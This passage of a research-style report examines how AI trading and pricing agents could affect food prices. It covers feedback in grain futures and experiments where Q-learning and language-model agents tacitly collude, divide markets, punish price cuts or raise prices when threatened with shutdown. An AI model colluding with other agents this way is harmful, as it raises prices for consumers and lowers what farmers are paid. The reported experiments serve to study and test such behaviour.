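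The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Researchers who studied it explain on the LSE blog that market makers can bear only limited risk, and that they did not take on large positions that day relative to the selling they faced. According to a theory by the economist Xavier Vives, summarised by IESE Business School, the people who most need to trade may then pay the most. In a grain market, those could be hedgers who have to cover a purchase that day.

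### How much price movement feeds on itself

Filimonov and colleagues tried to measure this kind of feedback in real commodity futures. They treated price changes as seismologists treat earthquakes, where each one makes another more likely for a while:

rate of price changes at time t = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate of changes caused by outside events, such as news, and φ is the extra rate still caused by an earlier change at time tᵢ. Adding up φ over all later times gives n, the average number of further changes that each change directly triggers. If n is 0.6, then 100 changes from outside trigger 60 more, those trigger 36, and so on, for a total of 250. Of these, 150 are self-generated, or 60 percent, so n is also the self-generated share.

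They estimated that at least 60 to 70 percent of commodity price changes were self-generated by 2012, compared with 20 to 30 percent earlier. In corn, soybeans and wheat, the share was 50 to 60 percent before the 2008 price peak. In the third quarter of 2010, when Russia banned wheat exports, it rose to about 60 percent in soybeans and 70 percent in corn and wheat.

These figures count price changes but ignore their size, so a change of a quarter of a cent counts as much as a jump of ten cents. The method also uses 10-minute windows, which are far too short to explain a price that stays high for months. The increase for grains is partly a guess, because the data for corn, soybeans and wheat were not good enough before the end of 2006. Filimonov and colleagues inferred the earlier level from stock index futures and European sugar.

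*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) raises a more basic objection. It re-examines earlier work that used the same approach on US stock index futures, but allows the effect of a price change to fade slowly instead of quickly. The self-generated share is then close to 100 percent throughout 1998 to 2011. The paper also tests the earlier method on artificial data in which that share stays constant and only the speed of reactions increases, and the method still shows the share rising steadily. On this account, automation made the feedback faster but did not increase the amount of it.

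Other researchers have found errors in the opposite direction. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) shows that a method that assumes a steady flow of news counts bursts of news as feedback when the flow is uneven. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) identifies five sources of mostly upward bias. This work doesn't justify using 0.6 or 0.7 in a stress estimate, but it does support the view that some feedback exists and that it predates trading agents.

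If automation had made the feedback more dangerous, sudden large price moves should have become more common. CFTC staff checked this using 2.2 billion transactions from 2012 to 2017 in 16 futures contracts, including crops. They calculated price changes over every three-minute window and kept the 100 largest in each contract. *Remarks of CFTC Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2018) reported that such moves had not become more frequent or larger, and that they tended to occur in volatile periods and around news. The CFTC (2018) concluded that the futures markets showed no signs of fragility.

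The first finding is more useful than the conclusion. Programs already did a large share of the trading in 2012, so the study has no period before automation to compare with, and it ends before anyone used language models to trade. A link with news also doesn't rule out amplification, because programs can enlarge a price move that news started.

The minutes after a crop report would be a good time to look for this effect. Park, an agricultural economist in Arkansas, found that corn and soybean prices become very volatile for 5 to 15 minutes after the USDA's monthly supply report and settle within about an hour. If prices regularly overshoot in those first minutes and then come back, something besides the news is moving them. If trading agents are responsible, the overshoot should grow as their share of trading grows.

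### When financial traders calm prices and when they don't

Whether the feedback in a stress estimate should be positive or negative depends on how speculators behave when prices move sharply. Sato's *The Role of Financial Traders for Price Responses to Shocks* studied this in 13 agricultural futures markets from 2006 to June 2024, using only weeks in which the spot price had moved a lot on the Monday. It split each change in the futures price into several parts, including one that followed the spot price and one that reflected trading between financial traders (speculators and index traders) and hedgers. Together these two parts explained 95 percent of the variation on average. Comparing the spot part alone with the sum of both gives an estimate of what the financial traders added.

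The financial crisis multiplied price moves by about 1.45 and the Ukraine war by 0.72, after controlling for commodity, year and season. Sato's explanation is that speculators normally profit by taking the other side of hedgers' trades, but in the financial crisis they were short of money themselves and could not do so. The Ukraine war mainly hurt hedgers, so speculators could still absorb their orders.

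The averages hide large differences between markets:

| Market | Change in volatility, financial crisis | Change in volatility, Ukraine war |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago wheat | +28% | 0% |
| Corn | +24% | +10% |
| Soybeans | +18% | −31% |
| Cocoa | +7% | −44% |

These multipliers would turn the fifty accounts' 3.5 percent move into 5.1 percent in a crisis like 2008 and 2.5 percent in one like 2022. The comparison is loose because Sato measured responses to spot prices, not to a burst of orders. Still, 5.1 percent is close to the 5 percent that trend-followers and margin calls produced in the example, so a feedback of 0.3 is at least not absurd.

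Sato also found that the calming effect during the war weakened as financial traders' share of open interest grew, and turned into amplification above 58 percent. The average share was close to that, at 55 percent, but it would be unwise to treat 58 percent as a safety limit because it is the point where a fitted line with an uncertain slope crosses zero. The share can also rise because hedgers leave, which Sato thinks happened in wheat during the war. If so, a high share may be a symptom of a troubled market rather than the cause.

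A larger problem is that Sato assumes futures prices do not affect spot prices. Many grain merchants base their prices on Chicago futures, so some of what he attributes to the spot market may have started with financial traders. His crisis period, September 2008 to June 2011, also begins after the 2008 price peak, so he cannot use it to show what caused the peak.

### What makes a price rise last

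The price effects described so far could disappear within hours. In the example, the accounts add 70,000 contracts to their holdings, equal to about 9.5 million tonnes of wheat. If they sell, they push the price back down. If they don't, delivery still ties the futures price to the price of actual wheat when the contracts expire. Thin trading alone can cause a jump lasting a few minutes, but wheat stays expensive for months only if somebody holds grain back or keeps paying more for it.

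A burst of trading by agents might lead owners to hold grain back to earn the higher futures price. It might also set off a panic in which importers order six months' supply instead of two and exporting countries ban exports. Either reaction could keep the price high after the agents have sold.

An assessor can test for this by checking futures deliveries and grain stocks. If futures rise and the spot price doesn't follow, merchants will deliver unusually large amounts of wheat against the expiring contracts. If both prices rise and stay up without a shortage, stocks should grow. Growth in stocks held by merchants who have sold futures against them would suggest speculation, while growth in those held by importers' grain boards would suggest fear.

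Researchers dispute the timing of the stock test. Stocks fell from 2005 to 2007, which is a main argument against a speculative bubble in 2007–08. Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues (2011), in *The Food Crises*, reply that this evidence comes too early, because farmers and food companies fix many sales and purchases in advance and so respond to a high price only after six months to a year. World grain stocks rose fastest between September 2008 and September 2009, about a year after the first price surge, as their theory predicts. But 2008 also brought a record harvest and a deep recession, either of which would have raised stocks.

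### Two models that fit the same spikes

The same group built the best-known model in which speculators do cause lasting food price spikes. Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues (2015), in *Accurate market price formation model with both supply-demand and trend-following*, describe the monthly change in FAO's food price index with one equation:

P(t+1) − P(t) = −a[P(t) − E(t)] + b[P(t) − P(t−1)] + money moving in from shares and bonds.

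E is the price that supply and demand would justify, and it rises smoothly as the United States turns more corn into ethanol. The first term pulls the price back towards E. The second represents trend-followers, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall. In the main fit, a is 0.098 and b is 1.29. If the index is 50 points above E and rose 10 points last month, the first term lowers it by 4.9 points and the second raises it by 12.9.

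With only four fitted constants, the equation follows the index closely from 2004 to March 2011, including the 2007–08 and 2010–11 peaks. The probability of a match this close by chance is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The equation also matched the index well over the ten months after the fit ended, turning down when prices did. Lagi and colleagues conclude that speculators caused the two peaks and ethanol caused the underlying upward trend.

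The fit is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about speculators than it looks, because the equation contains no data on what speculators bought or held. "Speculators" is the name given to a term, calculated from past prices, that makes price rises continue. Importers who panic when prices rise would produce the same term, as would governments that ban exports one after another, which is how Lagi and colleagues themselves explain the 2008 rice spike. They also chose to switch this term on in early 2007, when the US mortgage market fell, so the start date is an adjustable part of the model in addition to its four constants.

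The constants also imply that the swings grow, because b is greater than 1. Without the share and bond terms, the equation produces swings that last just under 12 months, each about four and a half times as large as the one before. A third bubble should therefore have been much larger than the first two, but world food prices drifted down in the years after 2011. *UPDATE February 2012 — The Food Crises* (2012) partly allowed for this, noting that the effect of trend-following could change if the amount of investors' money did. But if the constants have to change after each episode, the model is less useful for predicting prices than for explaining past ones.

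*Understanding agricultural market dynamics in times of crisis* (Kuhla, Kubiczek and Otto, 2025) reproduces the wheat price spikes of 2007–08 and 2010–11 with a rival model that has no futures traders. The model simulates a network of countries, each with a grain supplier, a buyer that keeps emergency stocks, and consumers. Its inputs include the actual harvest failures and export restrictions. Suppliers plan their sales over the coming year to earn the most, buyers compete for the grain, and the simulated world price rises much as the real one did. The model also matches yearly changes in regional consumption and stocks, which the equation for the food price index does not cover.

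Both models fit, so a good fit cannot show who was responsible. Kuhla and colleagues have the stronger case for wheat, because their inputs are actual events that anyone can check. Lagi and colleagues dismissed weather mainly because Australia's harvest had little connection with the world's, but that does not rule out failures in several regions at once. The two models still overlap, since a supplier that holds wheat back because the price may rise is speculating, even if it never trades futures. For a stress estimate, this means a jump in futures is most dangerous when harvests are already poor and exporters are nervous.

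### Price spikes since 2008

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was an obvious cause of the 2022 spike in wheat prices. Better Markets (2023) accepts this but argues that excessive speculation may have added significantly to the spike. It cites a report that wheat futures rose so steeply that some grain elevators, the firms that store farmers' grain, stopped buying from farmers for later delivery. If so, the futures market was temporarily not working for them, whatever caused the rise.

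The other evidence is mixed. According to Pro Farmer's *From net short to massive longs*, funds held more bought than sold contracts in Chicago wheat until 28 June 2022, and had not done so again by the end of 2025. They therefore held these positions during the spike and gave them up as it faded. That fits speculation, but it also fits funds that bought because of the war and sold when exports looked safer. Sato estimates that financial traders made no difference to the volatility of Chicago wheat in this period. Lodi, Garcia and colleagues at the brokerage StoneX judged in *Commodity prices show high volatility* that grain prices were still not nearly as volatile as around 2008.

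None of this evidence distinguishes automated funds from other funds. Language-model agents almost certainly played no part, because ChatGPT did not come out until that November. Older trading programs may have played a part, but the public position data cannot show whether they did.

Cocoa rose much further, from around $2,600 a tonne at the start of 2023 to more than $12,000 in December 2024, after poor harvests in Ivory Coast and Ghana. The cocoa market is small, so a given order should move the price more than it would in wheat. Sato's figures suggest that financial traders reduced cocoa's volatility by 44 percent, but his data stop in June 2024, before the price peaked. His two main factors also explain only 79 percent of the variation in cocoa futures, the lowest share of any market he studied. The cocoa spike is therefore poor evidence for or against automated funds.

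Grain prices jumped again in 2026. In January, corn fell sharply after the USDA raised its production estimate by more than traders had expected, and money managers switched to betting on lower prices (CME Group, *Soybean, corn and wheat futures fell*, 2026). By 9 March they were betting on higher prices again. That day, news of oil production cuts in the Middle East pushed May corn to $4.76 a bushel and May soybeans as high as $12.34 before soybeans fell back, according to CME Group's *Grain futures surge amid crude oil production cuts* (2026). Wheat also rose, partly because of fire warnings on the Southern Plains.

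Trend-following programs could explain why funds switched from selling to buying within two months, and did so in several crops at once. So could people trading on the news, since corn and soybean oil are both used to make fuel. The CFTC could partly distinguish these explanations by checking whether automated accounts bought before the price rose on 9 March or only afterwards. It can already see which orders carry the automated flag and which accounts belong to money managers.

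## Testing whether AI agents that sell goods learn to collude

Agents that all buy wheat futures at once can push the price up, but they have to sell those contracts later. Sellers who stop competing can keep a price high for years, and buyers pay it directly. Most experiments on AI collusion therefore concern sellers. Nearly all use simulated markets, and none of the experiments described here simulates a food market.

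### The competitive price, the monopoly price and the threat between them

Most of the pricing experiments use roughly the same small market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round both set a price, and customers buy from one of them or not at all. The demand formula in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) gives these profits per round:

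| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

The competitive price here is $1.47. When both sellers charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. This price is above cost because the products differ slightly, so a small price cut does not win every customer. A single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price, $1.92.

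Both sellers prefer $1.92, but each is tempted to undercut. If A cuts its price to $1.66, it earns 7.4 more that round, and it will go on doing so unless B reacts. Suppose B answers with a price war that returns both to $1.47 for good. A then loses 11.5 in every later round. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. Keeping the high price pays if

δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.8) ÷ (41.2 − 22.3) = 0.39.

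A firm that changes its prices daily values a dollar earned tomorrow almost as much as a dollar earned today, so it easily passes this test. It is harder for sellers to notice that a rival has cut its price and to settle on a high price without discussing it. If nobody would punish a price cut, each seller could profit by undercutting the high price, and a smarter program would soon do so.

### How a program can learn to punish

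Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table with a row for each situation, called a state, and a column for each action. Each cell holds the program's estimate of the total future profit from taking that action in that state, with later rounds counting for less. In the founding experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the state is the pair of prices the two sellers set in the previous round. Each seller can choose from 15 prices, so the table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells.

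Each round has three steps:

1. The program finds the row for the last two prices and picks the price with the highest estimate. With probability ε it picks a random price instead, to explore.
2. It earns a profit, π, and sees what the rival charged, which determines the next row.
3. It updates the cell it used: new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (π + δ × highest estimate in the next row).

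In the main version, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Suppose both sellers have been charging $1.92, and the cell for cutting to $1.66 holds 675, the discounted value of earning 33.75 every round. The program tries the cut and earns 41. The rival also lowers its price, and the highest estimate in the next row is only 600. The new estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 675 + 0.15 × (41 + 570), or about 665. The estimate fell even though the cut raised profit that round. After enough such rounds, the program stops undercutting.

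At first the agents choose every price at random. In the main version, about 67 percent of their choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 percent after a million.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level (0 percent) to the monopoly level (100 percent). Profits moved between 70 and 90 percent of the way in all the learning settings they tried, and 85 percent in the main version. On the scale used above, each seller earned about 32 per round instead of the competitive 22.

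They then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program dropped its price to about $1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut reduced the overall profit of the program that made it. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level. Most of the extra profit disappeared when programs had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profits. This is strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude in the strict sense, keeping prices high by punishing cuts.

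### Why the result may not carry over

The programs typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, or about 2,300 years for a merchant who changed prices once a day, though Calvano and colleagues note that prices start rising much earlier. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but the program would learn to cooperate with a simulated rival, and a real rival might respond differently.

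The two sellers also used the same algorithm with the same settings and learned together. Their final strategies varied a lot from session to session, so a program might not cooperate with one that had learned in a different session.

The market was also simple, since costs never changed and each seller saw the other's exact price after every round. Calvano and colleagues relaxed some of these simplifications. The profit measure fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. It stayed at 70 percent or more when demand varied at random, but fell below 60 percent when a competitor entered and left unpredictably, and many price cuts were then profitable. New suppliers coming and going may therefore protect buyers better than unstable demand does.

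### Language models as sellers

The first objection does not apply to language models because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it the last 100 rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profits. They did not give it the demand formula, suggest that it cooperate or tell it that its rival was a program.

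Prices rose well above the competitive level, and the wording of the instructions affected how far. When the prompt pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually sells more, the average price was $1.69, about halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the prompt instead stressed profit again, prices were higher, sometimes above $1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. A merchant could easily choose the second wording without meaning any harm. Asking the model first would not help much, since GPT-4 answered that this wording would not lead a seller to collude. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the second wording. The average price was $1.79, about 70 percent of the way to the monopoly price, although profits rose only 43 percent of the way to the monopoly level.

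It is less clear that punishment kept these prices high. When a rival cut its price by ten cents, agents with the second wording cut theirs by about one cent in the next round, and the effect then roughly halved each round. If they responded to larger cuts in the same proportion, a seller who undercut from $1.92 to $1.66 would lose only about 3 of the 7 it had gained. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction, but Fish and colleagues did not test this by forcing such a cut, whereas Calvano and colleagues had forced one.

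The agents seem to keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early round and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price was on average about four cents higher than in the original run. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The agents may therefore be avoiding a price war that their rival is unlikely to start. If so, one aggressive seller could do well against them. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with the two prompt wordings, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more.

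The same caution can hurt the people who sell to these agents. In repeated auctions between two bidders, where competition should push bids up to the item's full value, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5 percent of that value under one wording of the instructions and 0.6 percent under another. Farmers could be hurt in this way if food firms use such agents to bid for their grain and cattle.

### Dividing up markets

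Firms can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* with two firms that chose how much of each of two commodities to produce. Each commodity's price was 100 minus half its total quantity. One firm could make the first commodity for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs.

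Each commodity sells for about 63 if the firms compete, and for the monopoly price of 70 if each firm takes over the market where its cost is lower. In one run with GPT-4.1, the two agents divided the markets completely, and neither returned to the market it had left. Consumers' gain from trading fell to 73 percent of the competitive level, which implies prices of about 69.

A firm could have earned more in the short run by re-entering the other market. At those prices, it would earn about 1,800 a round at home and could make about 180 more there. But if both firms went back to competing in both markets, each would earn only about 1,440. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents stayed out because they expected retaliation.

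A simpler explanation is that each agent concentrates on whatever it makes most cheaply and neglects the rest. Lin and colleagues partly answer this, since the markets also split when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. But they did not force a firm to re-enter a market to see whether the other retaliated. Many of the six models they tried divided the markets, but only a few also held back output enough to hurt consumers.

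### When a high price is not collusion

In a double auction, the format futures exchanges use, buyers and sellers both post prices and trade when their prices meet. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, ran one with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Because sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and buyers at $100, the researchers took $90 as the competitive price.

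Sellers who could message each other tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher prices, but they did not clearly benefit. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while the sellers' total profit was 451 with messages and 613 without. The margins of error overlap for both measures. Buyers often refused the higher prices, and dividing total profit by profit per lot suggests that the sellers sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots with messages and about 80 without.

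Pressure from the chief executive had a larger effect. When the prompt included a message from the executive threatening to shut down agents with poor margins, the average price rose to $96.26. A warning that the exchange was monitoring messages lowered the average to $86.24 when used alone, but when the prompt included both messages, the average was $96.16. A firm's own profit targets could therefore undo the effect of a regulator's warning.

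Anyone who reads any of these prices as collusion is assuming that agents would otherwise reach the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, September 2026) found that they may not. The study repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, who each knew only their own price limit. The competitive price was $2.00. By the fifth round, trades typically differed from that price by 3.5 percent among Smith's human traders, but by 11.7 to 28.1 percent among three recent language models.

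Average prices in the last round erred in both directions, ranging from $1.82 with GPT-5.4 to $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collusion among sellers cannot explain a price that is too low. Many agents improved their offers one cent at a time and ran out of time to trade. Agrawal and colleagues had treated such small steps as a possible signal between colluding sellers. The human figures come from a single session, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, before calling a high price collusive, a tester needs to know what the same model charges when it has no reason to cooperate.

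### What weakens collusion between agents

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether their model could find the competitive price. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in the market with the $1.47 competitive price. Agents told to care only about the current round found that price, while agents told to value future profits settled at $1.80. The researchers then made the sellers differ in various ways and ran each variation ten times.

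| Sellers | Competitive price | Price reached | Price lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.47 | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.47 | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | $1.47 | $1.58 | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | $1.47 | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient | $1.33 | $1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient | $1.31 | $1.51 | 15% |

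Patience matters because an impatient seller ignores the threat of a price war. Data matter because a seller cannot punish a cut it doesn't see. If a rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the loss from punishment in the earlier condition shrinks by that factor:

δ ≥ 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 11.5ρ).

The required δ is 0.39 if the rival notices every price cut and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. In the experiment, the seller without data tended to keep its price at $1.60 while the other charged slightly less.

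Using models of different sizes hardly lowered the price. The larger model held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it, though this took more than twice as long. Pairing a language model with a trained Q-learning program was more disruptive. The two never settled on a common price in 1,000 rounds, and the lower of their final prices averaged 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. This supports the earlier doubt about programs that have not learned together.

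The results for more than two sellers are less reassuring than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level with three, four and five sellers, and conclude that collusion breaks down with five. But they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and the table shows the lower benchmarks calculated from the demand formula. Three sellers reached the exact monopoly price for their market. Five never settled on a common price, but even the lowest of their final prices averaged 15 percent above the competitive level for five sellers.

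A second model, GPT-5-mini, gave more extreme results. Two patient agents charged $2.31, or 57 percent above the competitive price. The increase was 36 percent when the agents had unequal patience and 42 percent when they had unequal data, so differences between sellers lowered prices but still left them higher than any DeepSeek pair's. At $2.31, however, each seller earns about 24 per round, barely more than under full competition, because so many customers leave. This looks more like bad pricing than successful collusion, although customers are worse off either way. Impatient GPT-5-mini agents priced too low, charging $1.05, which is close to cost. Patient agents did the same after Keppo and colleagues told them to avoid collusion. A firm has little reason to add such an instruction, and outsiders could not easily check that it had.

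### Where food has few sellers

The experiments apply best to markets where a few firms repeatedly sell to the same buyers and can see one another's prices. Several stages of the food supply chain nearly meet these conditions.

- **Grain merchants.** Four houses handle most of the world wheat trade, by the Clingendael estimate given earlier. Many of their sales are private, so a rival may not notice a discount. Where a state buyer announces the offers it receives, everyone notices.
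- **Local grain buyers.** A farmer may have only two or three grain stores within trucking distance, and they often post their bids every day. This resembles the two-bidder auctions, with farmers losing from low bids.
- **Meat packers.** Four companies slaughter most grain-fed cattle in the United States. They can gain both by paying ranchers less and by charging shops more.
- **Fertiliser makers.** A handful of firms sell most of the world's potash. If they raise its price, farmers may use less, and the harm shows up in the next harvest.

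The percentage price increases in the experiments would not carry over directly to wheat. In the two-seller market, a 22 percent price increase raises the margin over cost from 47 to 80 cents, or by 70 percent. Suppose a merchant's margin on wheat is 20 cents a bushel and collusion raises it by the same proportion, to 34 cents. The price of wheat, at 540.5 cents a bushel, then rises by only 2.6 percent, because the merchant pays nearly all of that for the grain. For a country importing a million tonnes a year, the extra cost is about $5 million a year. A price spike costs far more, but the extra cost from collusion continues after the spike ends.

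On the other hand, customers in the simulated market can choose to buy nothing, which people can't do with food. If all the local sellers of a staple colluded, they could raise its price much further than the model suggests. Competition from suppliers elsewhere limits the increase, so collusion is most dangerous where importing is slow or expensive.

### What the data-sharing cases add

The best real-world evidence on how food companies watch each other comes from US lawsuits over shared data. Agri Stats collects figures from meat producers and sends them reports comparing their performance. Consumers allege that major chicken producers reduced competition and raised prices. Martin (2026), in *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*, reports that in August 2026, after ten years of litigation, the consumers asked the court for final approval of a settlement with Agri Stats. Under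 the settlement, the company would remove competitors' individual prices and some rankings from its reports, and stop sending out some sales reports and market forecasts.

Related cases have also ended in settlements. In the turkey case, a federal judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $90 million, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026). Tyson's $48 million settlement with one group of pork buyers also has final approval (Law360's *Tyson, Pork Buyers Get Final OK For $48M Pork Price-Fix Deal*). However, Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* (2026) quotes an antitrust lawyer who expected a Justice Department settlement in May to make chicken, turkey and pork even more expensive.

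The egg case concerned a benchmark, a published price that other sales refer to. The authorities accused Cal-Maine, Versova and Hickman's of colluding to manipulate it, according to Law360's *Egg Producers Settle Collusion Claims From DOJ, States*. The three companies reached a deal with the Justice Department and 17 states in June 2026, Mishra (2026) reports in *US egg groups reach deal on pricing probe*. If contracts follow a benchmark, a few trades that move it can change the price of many more eggs.

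These settlements are not court findings of collusion, and the allegations concern people, not AI agents. But the cases show that food producers in concentrated industries have had access to detailed data about their rivals. Such data raise ρ, the chance of noticing a price cut. Software could get more out of the same reports by checking every figure as it arrives.

Removing names from a report may not be enough to hide what each producer charged. If only two producers of equal size supply a region and the report gives an average price of $1.00, the one that charged 95 cents can work out that the other charged $1.05. With ten producers, it could not work out each competitor's price. Keppo and colleagues see their 7 percent result as support for restricting shared data, but they took the data away from only one of two sellers. They did not test an industry-wide rule, which would take it away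 from every seller.

A regulator could test for collusion by running the pricing agents that food companies plan to use, with and without the shared reports. It would then force one agent to cut its price and record whether the others retaliate. The enforcement audit by Tran and Yu, described in the next section, also depends on whether agents retaliate. If the others don't retaliate and still no agent undercuts the high price, the agents are probably just pricing badly, and one better-designed competitor could bring the price down. If they retaliate and then return to the high price, a new competitor that undercut them would face the same retaliation.

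## Testing whether AI agents that trade on information learn to collude

Futures traders who know something about the harvest that others don't can collude by each trading less on that information, so that the price moves less against them. They cannot choose the price, as colluding sellers do. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether programs learn to limit their trades in this way. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether such programs punish a rival that stops limiting its trades. Both papers start from economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model of trading.

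### Two informed traders and a market maker

Each round of trading in Kyle's model has four steps:

1. Informed traders learn what the asset is worth, and each places an order.
2. Noise traders buy or sell at random, for reasons unrelated to what it is worth.
3. A market maker sees the total of all orders but not who placed them. It sets one price and takes the other side.
4. The asset's value becomes public, and everyone takes a profit or a loss.

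The market maker follows the earlier formula for price impact, so the price changes by λ times the net order.

Let v be the news, meaning the gap between the true value and the price before trading. Suppose there are two informed traders, and the news and the noise traders' net order each have a variance of 1. Each informed trader orders β units per unit of news. If one of them orders x while the other orders βv, the first expects a profit of

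x × [v − λ(x + βv)].

This is largest when x = (v − λβv) ÷ 2λ. Both traders face the same problem, so x = βv and β = 1 ÷ 3λ. The market maker picks the λ that makes the price right on average for any given total order, which is λ = 2β ÷ (4β² + 1). Both equations hold when β is 0.71 and λ is 0.47. The two traders together then move the price by about 67 percent of the news (2 × 0.71 × 0.47).

A cartel would maximise its joint profit, X(v − λX), by choosing a total order X of v/(2λ). If λ stays at its competitive value of 0.47, each trader orders 0.53 per unit of news and the price reflects half of the news. Joint profit is then one eighth higher than under competition.

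In wheat, suppose that typical news is worth 10 cents a bushel and that the noise traders' net order is typically 1,000 contracts.

| For 10 cents of news | Competing | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Each trader's order | 707 contracts | 530 contracts |
| Price move | 6.7 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Profit per bushel | 3.3 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Joint profit | $236,000 | $265,000 |

Each member of the cartel can earn more in a single round by trading more. If one raises its order to 795 contracts while the other stays at 530, its profit rises from about $133,000 to $149,000 and the other's falls to $99,000. If the other then competed in every later round, each would earn $118,000 a round. Staying at 530 therefore pays if a dollar of profit in the next round is worth at least (149 − 133) ÷ (149 − 118), or about 53 cents, today.

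That condition is easy to meet only if the other trader detects the cheating. It observes the price but not its rival's order, and 265 extra contracts are easy to miss among random orders of about 1,000. It would need about 57 rounds of similar news to detect the cheating with reasonable confidence. In the pricing experiments, a seller could see a rival's price cut after a single round.

### What restrained trading does to food prices

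This kind of collusion makes the price of wheat respond less to news, good or bad, but does not raise the average price. If informed traders learn of a drought that justifies a 10-cent rise, the price goes up by 5 cents instead of the 6.7 cents it would have risen if they had competed, so an importer who buys that day pays less. The importer pays more if the traders learn of good rain, because the price falls by 5 cents instead of 6.7. The rest of the move comes when the news gets out. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, called the programs' behaviour price-fixing, which is misleading because they restrict their orders and do not set a price.

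Yan Ji, one of the three economists behind the original study, explains in HKUST Business School Magazine that colluding traders let the market absorb their information gradually, without large price swings. This delay could still worsen a shortage, because people keep using grain they should be saving. In the earlier example, only consumers can close a 3 percent shortfall, so the price has to rise 60 percent for a year. Suppose informed traders know about the shortfall a month before everyone else. If they compete, the price rises 40 percent in that month, and must then stay about 61.8 percent above its starting level for the other eleven months to make up for the grain that people didn't save. If they collude, the price is 30 percent above its starting level in the first month and about 62.7 percent above it afterward. A whole month of collusion adds less than one percentage point to the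 peak, and a delay of hours or days would add almost nothing.

Thinner trading is a bigger concern. The figures above keep λ fixed, so the cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker. A real market maker would notice its losses and respond. Letting λ adapt in the model raises it from 0.47 to 0.50, so every order moves the price 6 percent more. The cartel's gain shrinks from 12.5 to 6 percent, and the noise traders now pay for it. In a grain market, they would include hedgers, whose orders depend on when they buy or sell grain, not on private information.

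A 6 percent increase in price impact would slightly enlarge the price move caused by a burst of similar orders. In the earlier stress estimate, 50 accounts moved the wheat price by 3.5 percent, and trend-followers and margin calls brought the total to 5 percent. With 6 percent more impact at each step, the total becomes 5.4 percent.

Restraint could also make a spike smaller. If the informed agents have all misread the same crop report, a cartel trades less on the error than competing agents would, so it moves the price 5 cents in the wrong direction instead of 6.7. Correlated errors are therefore a more serious problem for food prices than this form of collusion, unless the agents learn to do more than hold back.

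### How Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested it

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs, the same kind that Calvano and colleagues used for sellers. In each round, two programs trade a new short-lived asset, such as a futures contract about to expire. Each program sees the asset's exact value, along with the previous round's price and value, and chooses among 15 order sizes. Its table has a cell for each combination of these inputs and an order size, 46,500 in all. The market maker also learns how to set prices, using the last 10,000 rounds.

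They also added a fourth group, information-insensitive investors, who ignore the news, buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above. These could be pension funds that hold a contract until it expires as a hedge, or small investors who trade on price charts. When there are many of them, the market maker can pass most orders on to them, and it puts more weight on avoiding a large position of its own than on getting the price exactly right.

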